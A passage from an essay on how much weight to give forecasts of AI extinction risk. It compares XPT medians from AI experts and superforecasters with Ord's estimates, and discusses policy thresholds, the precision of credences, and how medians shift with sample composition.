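Karger also argued that refusing to use forecasts doesn't remove them from policy. People debating AI already assume that the risk is or isn't large enough to deserve attention, and they rarely state that assumption. A published number at least gives people something definite to disagree with. Estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is 10% are also too unreliable to show that it is negligible.

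Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This advice is sensible, but it is of little use in deciding on measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial.

A government may need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk of AI extinction, and the government would accept its cost for a reduction of at least 0.01 percentage points. The rule is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. The median estimates in the XPT were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, so both groups would support the rule despite the eightfold difference. If the rule cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1% and the two groups would disagree about whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object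 that agreement between two unreliable medians doesn't show that the risk is above 0.1%, especially when many superforecasters put it far lower.

### How precise can an estimate be?

Ord wrote that his estimates should be treated as giving the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His 10% for AI therefore represents a range from about 3% to 30%. Aird doubted that the estimates were even that precise. The XPT gives his doubt some support, since the AI experts' answers to a single question covered a far wider range.

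It is unclear what it means for a credence to be wrong by a factor of three, because there is no true credence to compare it with. Ord might mean that more thought or evidence could easily change his estimate by that much, or that an equally well-informed person could arrive at 3% or 30%. The spread among experts is a fair test of his range only in the second case, because people can disagree by a factor of 1,000 while each is very settled in their own view.

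A range like this also affects the best single estimate. Someone who thinks 3.3%, 10% and 30% are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 14%. With a factor of ten in each direction, the values would be 1%, 10% and 100%, and the average would be 37%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, an estimate of 10% can be at most ten times too low, but it could be a thousand times too high. Anyone who doubts Ord's factor of three therefore has much more room to extend the range below his 10% than above it.

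Precise probabilities are useful in some kinds of forecasting. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding forecasts of world events into a few broad categories made them less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. They could measure this because they knew the outcomes.

Median estimates of extinction risk are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they shift with who is included. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who answered in the XPT, but 0.225% among the 78 included in the comparison with the later survey. The AI experts' median fell from 3% to 2% when the group shrank from 29 people to 21. In both cases, the individual forecasts were unchanged.
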